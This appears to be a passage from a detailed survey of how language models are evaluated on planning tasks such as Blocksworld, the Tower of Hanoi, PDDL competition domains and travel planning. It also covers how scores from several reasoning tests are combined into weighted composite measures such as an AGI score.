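The ordering task also has a shortcut, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. The question is always about the two ends of the line, and the person at the front appears in only one comparison, which shows her ahead of somebody. A solver who finds that sentence can answer without following the chain. Failures on long lines may therefore come from missing or misreading one sentence among a thousand rather than from losing track of a long proof. Asking about two people who are far apart and well inside the line would remove the shortcut and make proof depth matter.

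## Planning puzzles as tests of multistep search

In a proof, whatever the solver has shown stays true, so an unnecessary step only wastes time. Actions in a planning puzzle change the situation, so a step that achieves one part of the goal can undo another part or put it out of reach. A planner may therefore have to look several steps ahead to tell whether a step is good.

### States, actions and search

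A planning task has four parts:

- The states are the situations that can arise, each described by the facts that are true in it.
- The actions lead from one state to another. Each has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.
- The initial state is where the solver starts.
- The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end.

In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand rearranges blocks on a table. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, take one off another block (unstack) or place one on another block (stack). To stack A on B, the hand must be holding A, and B must have nothing on it. Afterwards A is on B and the hand is empty.

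Suppose C stands on A, B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly. The obvious approach is to achieve the two parts of the goal one after the other, and it fails in either order:

- If the hand starts with "A on B", it puts C on the table and stacks A on B. Now B has to go onto C, but A is on top of it, so the hand must take A off again.
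- If the hand starts with "B on C", it can stack B on C at once. But A is now at the bottom of the pile, and the hand must take B off C to reach it.

In the solution, the hand starts on "A on B" by putting C on the table, interrupts that work to stack B on C, and then finishes it by stacking A on B. This takes six actions, two for each block, and no plan is shorter because all three blocks have to move.

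A solver that doesn't see this can search for it. In the initial state, the hand can only unstack C or pick up B. If it takes C, it can put C on the table, on B or back on A. If it takes B, it can put B on the table or on C. That makes five sequences of two actions. With b choices at every step, there are b^d sequences of d actions, which is 729 for three choices and six steps but 10^20 for ten choices and twenty steps. Many sequences lead to the same state, but the number of states also grows quickly. Three blocks can stand on the table in 13 arrangements, and ten blocks in almost 59 million.

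Breadth-first search tries all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on. The first plan it finds is a shortest one, but the search is far too slow for large tasks. Practical planners therefore use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and explore the most promising states first. One common heuristic is computed as if actions never made anything false. In the three-block problem, "B on C" then takes two actions (pick up B, stack it) and "A on B" takes three (unstack C, pick up A, stack it), because the hand still counts as empty while it holds C. The estimate is therefore 5 actions, while the shortest plan takes 6.

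Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested this estimate on tasks whose shortest plans had at most 12 actions. Across three kinds of task, its average rank correlation with the length of the shortest plan was .93, compared with .40 for a neural network they had built for the purpose. At least for small tasks, evaluators can estimate how long a plan has to be without solving the task or trying it on people.

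### Checking a plan and judging its length

Planning researchers write tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A domain file defines the possible facts and actions, and a task file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. The stacking action and the three-block problem look like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
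  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))

(:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
       (clear c) (clear b) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

A program can check any plan for such a task. The usual one, VAL, starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then checks whether the goal holds. Evaluators therefore need no answer key, and a model gets credit for a valid plan even if nobody had thought of it. This is an advantage over number series, where a solver can lose the mark for preferring an unusual rule. Checking is also strict, since one impossible action among several hundred invalidates the whole plan.

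Evaluators can accept any valid plan, which researchers call satisficing planning, or require a shortest one, which they call optimal planning. A valid plan can be much longer than the shortest one. Suppose ten blocks form a tower, and the goal is to have the top block on the table and the other nine still stacked in the same order. The shortest plan has two actions. A solver could also take the whole tower apart (18 actions) and rebuild the lower nine blocks (16 actions), without working out which blocks can stay where they are.

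### PlanBench and disguised tasks

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University began testing language models on such tasks in 2022, and their collection became the benchmark PlanBench. Early language models did badly even on its small Blocksworld tasks, which have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 or fewer actions. The group concluded that the models could not work out what each action would change and were instead retrieving plans that looked roughly right. Kambhampati later argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can usefully propose plans for a separate program to check.

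Part of the evidence came from obfuscated tasks, which replace meaningful names with random strings or unrelated words but keep the structure. In one version, Mystery Blocksworld, nothing in the text suggests blocks or stacking. This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which never uses the names' meanings, but the early language models failed almost completely.

Debnath and colleagues gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, disguising them further each time by replacing a larger share of the names of facts and actions.

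| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The shortest plans stayed the same, so apart from chance, only the names can explain the drop. With 40 tasks, chance can noticeably affect the results, so only the overall decline from 27 solved tasks to 16 is worth interpreting. The model increasingly wrote malformed actions or actions whose preconditions didn't hold, but it never refused to answer.

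Newer models can solve nearly all the tasks in parts of PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks from four of its sets, described in ordinary language. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved between 97% and 99% of each set, including Mystery Blocksworld. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged only 28% across the four sets and solved 7% of an obfuscated logistics set. This result may not reflect its planning ability, because the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same sets. GPT-5.4 may have answered with little written reasoning. When it only had to translate each task into PDDL for a planning program, with helper models to repair mistakes, it reached 90% on one set and 100% on the other three.

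### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), set off a public argument about whether reasoning models can plan. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other models on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step: the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, a river crossing and Blocksworld. A simulator checked every move.

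The Tower of Hanoi resembles the Tower of London but uses disks of different sizes. All n disks start on one peg, and the solver has to move them to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver first moves the upper n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target, then the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives

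M(n) = 2^n − 1.

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at about seven or eight disks. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on large ones. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they were well below their output limit. Even giving them the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise to larger cases.

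The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most clearly correct criticism concerns the river crossing puzzle, in which n actors and their n agents share a boat and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Apple had included such cases and counted them as failures. Apple dropped these cases in its revised version and replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

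Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. Each move takes about ten tokens to list, so a full solution would exceed a limit of 64,000 tokens at 12 or 13 disks. Most models collapsed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. Lawsen suggests that they stopped early to save space, and cites a model that broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would leave a short, correct list, whereas Apple's simulator found wrong moves, typically at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

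In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, even though no single answer was long.

Another possibility is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes a sequence of T moves with probability p^T. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length at which its chance of success falls to s:

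H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets 99% of moves right has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing about 69 moves without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 693. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. At 99.9% per move, the model has a 60% chance of solving the puzzle with nine disks, 36% with ten, 13% with eleven and 2% with twelve. On a graph this drop looks like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move hasn't changed.

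However, a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's data. If the first mistake typically comes around move 40, the error rate is about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed them. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew, perhaps because it reasoned less about each one.

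Sinha and colleagues argue that failures like these are errors in executing a correct plan. To test execution alone, they removed the need to plan by giving models a table of words with numbers and telling them which words to look up and add to a running total. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four additions in one go. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. Models without extended reasoning also made more mistakes when their earlier output contained mistakes.

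Apple's finding that the solution procedure didn't help fits this account well. If the models already knew the procedure, being told it would make no difference. The Tower of Hanoi requires no search. Every other move shifts the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and the move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. The trial was small, and the models could have recalled the program, since it is a textbook exercise. But the result suggests that the models didn't fail the puzzle for lack of a method.

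So the collapse was real for the models of early 2025, and output limits don't explain it. It is good evidence that these models could not carry out a long procedure reliably, but poor evidence about how well they search. *LEAD* (2026), a later benchmark for these puzzles, supplies the best strategy and asks for the position after each move, so evaluators can tell whether a model chose a bad move or lost track of the position.

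The river crossing is a better test of search, but its size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it for 100 actor-agent pairs with a boat for four. This takes little search. Two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this takes everyone over in 197 crossings without separating an actor from their agent. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where this routine is impossible and few sequences work.

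### New tasks from a planning competition

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much broader test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They took eight domains, or kinds of task, from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen them before. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and a planning program needed more than 1,000 actions for some of them.

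Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and any plan that passed VAL counted as correct. Three conventional planners ran on the same tasks with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The strongest was Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition. The researchers then repeated the test with every action, fact and object renamed to a random string.

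| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children, some with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (operating a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
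| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a maze) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The other two planners, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204 tasks. Among older models, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, but none after obfuscation. Obfuscation also reduced the number of tasks solved by DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93 and by Gemini 3 Pro from 233 to 203. Some valid plans were extremely long, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729 actions for the lift.

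These results refute the view that language models can't plan, at least in the sense of producing valid plans for formally described tasks. Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is less solid, because it depends entirely on Childsnack and Spanner, where Gemini solved 36 more tasks than the planner. Corrêa and colleagues name these two as domains with repetitive action patterns, where language models do especially well. On the other six domains together, Gemini solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu 181. A competition with different domains could easily have had a different winner. The planner also uses far less computation, since it runs on a single processor core and often finishes within seconds.

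When the tasks were obfuscated by removing meaningful names, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini wrote much more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so they were still harder for it.

Gemini's reasoning also showed that it often recognised the disguised puzzles. Sokoban, for example, is recognisable from a grid in which one object pushes another, even if every word is gibberish. Gemini consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and may then have used methods it had learned for them. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

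Recognition may have helped Gemini with some tasks, but it can't be the main explanation for the good results. Gemini lost seven tasks in each group of domains, going from 141 solved tasks to 134 in the four it didn't recognise and from 104 to 97 in the ones it did. If recognition explained the results, Gemini should have done much worse in the domains it didn't recognise.

One weakness in this argument is that Gemini's public interface shows only a summary of its reasoning, which leaves out much of the detail, as a Google DeepMind study of the closely related Gemini 3 Pro points out. The model might have recognised Spanner without the summary mentioning it. But the same summaries consistently revealed the other four domains, so it would be odd if they had left out these four every time.

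### Whether a valid plan shows search

A model can produce a valid plan without comparing alternatives. Corrêa and colleagues report that in Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This routine always produces a valid plan, though sometimes one far longer than necessary. It also solves the Sussman anomaly, which simple planners famously fail on, in the minimum of six actions, because only C has to be moved to the table before building starts. The anomaly therefore can't show whether a language model searches.

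Plan length offers a better clue, since a solver that considers alternatives should avoid unnecessary moves. The Google DeepMind study, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* by Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), measured it in large Blocksworld tasks. In most of them, a few target blocks were buried in separate towers and had to form a new tower. The shortest plan then has a known length. Every block on top of a target goes to the table, which takes two actions, and every target except the lowest takes two more:

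shortest length = 2 × (number of covering blocks) + 2 × (number of targets − 1).

In the easiest task with several targets, seven blocks cover one target and three cover the other, so the plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions. The task is difficult partly because the description lists the facts in random order. To find out which blocks are stacked on block 3, the model has to find that block 34 is on block 3, then that block 26 is on block 34, and so on.

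The detailed results are:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Solved by LAMA | Solved by Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini plans of minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target in very tall towers | 48 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| One target per tower, more and more towers | 43 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Towers, heights and targets all growing | 33 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Two targets per tower | 50 | 10 | 18 | 5 |

Bohnet and colleagues write that the model tracks the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". That is roughly true of its valid plans for the first three kinds of task, but it produced no valid plan for 113 of the 174 tasks. The comparison with LAMA also favors the model, because LAMA had only 60 seconds per task, rather than the 30 minutes it had in the competition tasks.

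In the first three kinds of task, finding a plan of minimum length isn't evidence of search. The targets are in different towers, so a solver can get the shortest plan by clearing and then stacking each target in turn. Several of the invalid plans had the right length, including one of 540 actions, which looks like a slip in carrying out the correct routine.

With two targets per tower, the routine is no longer enough, because the shortest plan has to uncover some targets just when they can go straight onto the new tower, without being put on the table first. Gemini found the shortest plan for only five of these tasks, and most of its other valid plans were 20% to 35% longer than necessary. LAMA did better on the smallest tasks, finding the shortest plan for all of the first five, while Gemini found it for three. On larger tasks, LAMA's plans became much less efficient. For one task with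 12 towers, LAMA used 260 actions and Gemini used 182, while the minimum is 152.

The amount of reasoning also suggests that Gemini follows a routine. It used about 47 tokens for each action of the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. A solver that explored many wrong branches would presumably need more tokens per action on larger tasks. Bohnet and colleagues likewise conclude that the model simulates a procedure step by step, and its reasoning summaries list the blocks to remove from each tower in order.

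They also rewrote the tasks as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks. Gemini solved 14 of the 48 tall-tower tasks in this form, compared with 13 in the original, and it solved some tasks that it had failed as Blocksworld. So the routine doesn't depend on the word "block". This is a milder change than using random strings, though, because the operations still have descriptive names such as "detach node".

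Sokoban is more informative about search because it has dead ends. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, and no simple routine avoids this. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, while the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The models can therefore solve some tasks that seem to require looking ahead, but Sokoban is one of the domains where the planner keeps a clear lead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that chose one step at a time. They made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered, while a version that compared possible futures before each step stayed on a correct path for much longer.

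Planning is usually defined as finding a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, so a model that applies a suitable routine to an unfamiliar task is still planning. A person sorting out a pile of boxes would probably also put them all on the floor first. To measure search in particular, an evaluator needs tasks where routines fail or waste moves, and has to score the length of the plans as well as their validity.

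### Planning from ordinary requests

Google's Natural Plan benchmark describes planning tasks in ordinary language rather than PDDL, such as finding a time for a meeting or arranging a trip through several cities with limited direct flights. La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash solved 93% of the calendar tasks, 84% of the meeting tasks and 98% of the trip tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 83% of the calendar tasks and 85% of the meeting tasks, but only 5% of the trip tasks.

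The gap on the trips seems to come largely from how travel days are counted. The answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, while the GPT models the researchers examined counted it only for the city of departure. The trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik from Hendrycks and colleagues follows the answer key's convention, since stays totaling 16 days have to fit into a 14-day trip. A solver who reads the rule differently can plan well and still get the answer wrong. Some calendar tasks also had several correct solutions, but the key accepted only one.

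La Malfa and colleagues had no checker like VAL for Natural Plan, so they used GPT-5-mini to compare each plan with the reference answer. When GPT-5-mini graded the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the success rate for a task varied by up to 12 percentage points. They also regard the Natural Plan tasks as closer to satisfying a set of constraints than to planning a long series of actions. This may be why adding a planning program helped GPT-5.4 so much on PlanBench but hardly at all on Natural Plan.

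*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, kept the ordinary language but returned to automatic checking. In its 120 travel tasks, the model has to look up flights, hotels, opening hours and prices in a database and write a timetable, precise to the minute, that stays within a budget. Some constraints appear only during the search, such as an attraction being closed on the day of the visit. Another language model converts the finished timetable into a fixed format, and a program checks eight aspects of the trip's feasibility and whether it meets the traveller's own wishes. The benchmark also has 120 shopping tasks, in which a model may have to choose a more expensive item because a coupon makes the whole basket cheaper.

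The best model in January 2026, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, passed 88.5% of the feasibility checks and met all of the traveller's wishes in 83% of the tasks, but only 35% of its trips were entirely correct. Strict scoring accounts for most of this difference, because a trip must pass all nine checks to count as correct. If the checks failed independently, about 31% of trips would pass (0.885^8 × 0.833). A moderate rate of unrelated mistakes would therefore produce much the same result, although the researchers see the low figure as a sign that models struggle to combine correct parts into a coherent whole.

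Scores rose quickly. By March, according to the benchmark's leaderboard from Qwen (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.5% of the trips entirely right.

Gemini 3 Pro planned 0.7% of the trips correctly in January, although it had solved 233 of the 360 competition tasks, one fewer than Scorpion Maidu. A PDDL file contains every relevant fact, whereas a travel planner has to find the facts it needs. Gemini met all of the traveller's wishes in only 25% of the travel tasks, so it may often have failed before the difficult planning began.

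Even a feasible trip may not be what the traveller wanted. In *Trip+* (2026), where travellers change their requests during the conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the most feasible plans of the larger models but did less well on preferences that were not strict requirements.

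## Combining the parts into one weighted score

A model tested on series, syllogisms and planning tasks ends up with several scores. To say in one number how well it reasons, evaluators usually take a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's score on part i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that part. The weights add up to 1, so S also lies between 0 and 1.

A weighted score depends on several choices that can't be seen in the formula. The evaluator has to choose the tasks, and leaving out planning is the same as giving it a weight of zero. They also have to choose a scale, because the same result could be entered as "80% correct", as "better than 60% of people" or as a pass, and then set the weights. Adding the scores also means accepting that a strength in one part can make up for a weakness in another.

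Some evaluators set weights without noticing when they average over all the questions in a test. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A plain average therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, although there is no reason to think law is a better sign of general intelligence.

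### From test results to points

Hendrycks and colleagues are unusually explicit about these choices. On-the-spot reasoning is worth 10 of the 100 points in their AGI score, and Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten points among five parts:

| Part | Points | Test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 4 | Raven's matrices, compared with people | 0 | 2 |
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0 | 0 | 2 |
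| Theory of mind | 2 | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 90% on Natural Plan and 90% on PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors in Wisconsin card sorting | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 0 | 7 |

A Raven's matrix is a grid of figures with one missing, and the solver works out which figure completes the pattern. The researchers test the model on two private sets of these puzzles and average its percentiles, meaning the share of people it outperforms. An average at or above the 50th percentile earns one point, and one at or above the 90th earns two. They score the puzzles separately as verbal descriptions and as pictures, for a maximum of four points. GPT-5's two points probably came from the verbal version, since it got no points for visual reasoning elsewhere in the assessment.

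A model that reaches 86% on LogiQA 2.0, the human level, gets both points for deduction if it also passes checks for memorisation and robustness. The planning thresholds are necessary but not sufficient, so a grader may still withhold the point. Hendrycks and colleagues want people to judge the tasks with the best tests available at the time, and they accept that graders' totals may differ.

Thresholds discard information. Models that score 85% and 86% on LogiQA 2.0 are practically equal, but the second gets a fifth of all the reasoning points and the first may get none of them. GPT-4 likewise got a zero even though, with eight examples to learn from, it solved 96% of the deductive problems that Abe and colleagues gave it.

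A threshold can also be ambiguous. In the tests by La Malfa and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 92% over the three kinds of Natural Plan task but scored 84% on the meeting tasks, so it passes if the 90% threshold applies to the average and fails if it applies to each kind. GPT-5.4 averaged only 58%, largely because of its convention for counting travel days, which could make it lose the whole planning point.

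### Why these weights

All ten broad abilities in the AGI score have the same weight. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose this to favour breadth and because they are agnostic about which abilities matter most in AI systems. In people, tests of fluid reasoning strongly predict performance on other cognitive tasks, which could be an argument for giving reasoning more than a tenth of the points. The researchers decided against this because the correlation may not hold for AI.

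Giving every entry equal weight still favors abilities that are split into several entries. This list has separate entries for working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval, so memory gets 30 points and reasoning gets 10. Planning gets one point as part of reasoning, and would get ten if it had its own entry.

Induction gets four points within reasoning because the researchers test it in two formats and don't want to favour either. They don't explain why planning counts half as much as deduction.

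They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and warn that the total "could be misleading" because a sum can hide a critical failure. In their example, a system scores 90 points overall but none for long-term memory storage, so it would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing the separate scores along with the total.

Some conclusions don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities, so no weighting could put GPT-4 ahead. A system with full marks everywhere would score 100 under any weights, so the weights don't affect what counts as AGI in this scheme. They do affect intermediate scores, such as GPT-5's 57, and comparisons between models with different strengths.

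### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models get these scores:

| | Induction | Deduction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the three parts are weighted 4:2:1, as in the AGI score, A gets (4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 + 0.2) / 7 = 0.714 and B gets 0.700. If they are weighted equally, A gets 0.567 and B gets 0.767. Changing only the weights therefore moves A from slightly ahead of B to far behind it.

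A small change in the weight of induction could reverse A's lead over B. A is 0.3 better than B at induction, 0.2 worse at deduction and 0.7 worse at planning. If deduction has a weight of 2 and planning a weight of 1, A is ahead only when the weight of induction is more than (2 × 0.2 + 0.7) / 0.3, or about 3.7. Lowering that weight from 4 to 3.5 would put B ahead.

Thresholds can also reverse the order. Suppose the induction scores are percentiles on both versions of the matrices, and a model gets all the points for deduction or planning if it reaches the threshold and none otherwise. A then has four points, all for induction. B has two for induction and one for planning, but none for deduction because its 80% on LogiQA 2.0 is below the 86% threshold. If B improved by six percentage points there, it would gain two points and win 5 to 4 instead of losing 4 to 3.

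The choice of weights matters more when models perform similarly. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests how far models change their manner of speaking when a prompt calls for it, uses a composite score with four constants chosen by judgement. Under the other composite rules tested, the same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom, but the order of the top three depended on the weights.

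*FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use tools in long financial tasks, was more stable. Its overall score is an "unweighted" mean of nine measures, but a language model judges six of them, so its judgments make up two-thirds of the score. The developers checked whether this mattered by dropping each measure in turn and ranking the 13 models again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order and falls as pairs swap. It never went below 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs swapped in any new ranking.

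### Whether a strength can offset a weakness

In a weighted sum, a gain anywhere can cancel a loss elsewhere. Researchers who object to this can use a different kind of average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages called power means:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The smaller p is, the more a low score on one part lowers the result.

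| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.567 | 0.767 |
| Geometric mean | 0.476 | 0.756 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.386 | 0.745 |
| Minimum | 0.200 | 0.600 |

B's score barely changes until the last row because its scores on the parts are fairly even, while A's score drops a lot because of its poor planning. A geometric mean weighted 4:2:1 gives A 0.647 and B 0.690, so A no longer leads even with the weights that favoured it.

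The right way to combine the scores depends on what the combined score is for. If a user has many separate jobs, of which four-sevenths need induction, two-sevenths deduction and one-seventh planning, the weighted arithmetic mean is the share of jobs the model can be expected to complete. If every job requires the model to find a rule, draw a conclusion from it and then make a plan, the model must succeed at all three steps. If failures at each step are independent, its chance of doing so is the product of the three scores, which is 0.108 for A and 0.432 for B.

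Fourati argues that general intelligence is more like the second case, because a severe weakness in one ability limits what a system can do with the others. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point when they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, but they still add up the scores. When Fourati recalculated GPT-5's reasoning score, it fell from 70% with the arithmetic mean to 19.0% with the weighted geometric mean and 5.5% with the unweighted one.

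The drop reflects a real zero in GPT-5's scores, but the figures 19.0 and 5.5 mean very little. A geometric mean is zero whenever one of the scores is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation. To avoid this, Fourati replaced zeros with 0.000001. Using 0.01 instead gives 48% and 35%. Besides, GPT-5 got its zero by missing a threshold for card-sorting errors, and a model that just misses such a threshold gets the same zero as one that sorts at random.

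Fourati's preferred summary averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 an overall AGI score of 24%. Fourati supports this summary by noting that 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean to the scores of about 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two different scales can be close by accident, and the designers of a puzzle set decide how hard it is.

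Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, recommend the minimum of the part scores as the default for safety-critical uses and whenever a failure in one part undermines another, as when a well-written answer is false. They accept that it would be too strict elsewhere, since a model that excels at nine things out of ten would be scored only on the tenth. They mainly ask evaluators to state which rule they use.

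To show how much the rule matters, they ranked 54 models on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard from Stanford, by their mean and by their lowest score over ten tests. The two top fives had no model in common. But the lowest scores consistently came from translation, where the leaderboard uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Even good translations can have a low BLEU score because there are many ways to translate a sentence. So ranking by the lowest score seems to have ranked the models mostly by translation. The parts have to be on a common scale before models can be compared by their lowest score.

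### Stated weight and actual influence

A part's influence on the ranking depends on how widely the models' scores on it vary, as well as on its weight. Suppose models all score between 97% and 99% on induction, but between 20% and 90% on planning. With weights of 4:2:1 for induction, deduction and planning, induction can add at most 4/7 × 0.02, or about 0.011, to the gap between two totals, while planning can add up to 1/7 × 0.7, or 0.1. Planning therefore has almost nine times the influence of induction, with a quarter of the weight. If every model had the same induction score, that part would add the same amount to each total and couldn't affect the order.

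Designers of country and university rankings have the same problem. *Weights and Importance in Composite Indicators*, a paper from the European Commission's research centre, measures the influence of a part with the correlation ratio:

influence of part i = Var(E[S | xᵢ]) / Var(S)

The influence of part i is the share of the variation in the total that one could predict from part i alone. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, 2013) examined five indices, including the Human Development Index and two popular university league tables. In many cases, a part's declared importance was very different from its influence, and often no choice of weights could have made the two match.

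Correlations between the parts can make the intended balance of influence unattainable. If two parts have the same spread, a linear correlation of 0.9 and weights of 4:1, their influences, measured as squared correlations with the combined score, are 0.99 and 0.87. Even with no weight at all, the second part would have an influence of 0.9², or 0.81, because models that do well on the first part also tend to do well on the second. An evaluator who wants induction to matter four times as much as deduction may therefore be unable to achieve this if scores on the two are highly correlated.

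For language models, saturation is the more obvious difficulty. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the official results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 52 benchmarks, most of them for some kind of reasoning. On 27 benchmarks, at least one company's models had reached 80%. Most of the 27 tested logic and common sense, mathematics, general knowledge or reading. Of the 25 benchmarks on which no company's models had reached 80%, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. Companies also tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it.

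Deveci and Ataman overstate the case when they conclude that models have passed nearly all the benchmarks from before 2025, since their own percentages leave ten of these unsolved, out of 37 at most. A threshold of 80% is also a loose definition of saturation, because a test can still separate a model that scores 82% from one that scores 97%. But the general trend is clear enough, and it means a score with fixed weights changes its meaning over time. As models master the older parts, the ranking comes to depend on the parts that are still hard.

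In the AGI score, GPT-5 already has full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, so half of the reasoning points no longer help to compare models at its level or above. A better model can gain only the two points GPT-5 lacks for induction and the one it lacks for adaptation. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Given how well the strongest models of late 2026 do on grid puzzles and on games without instructions, some of them may well get all ten reasoning points.

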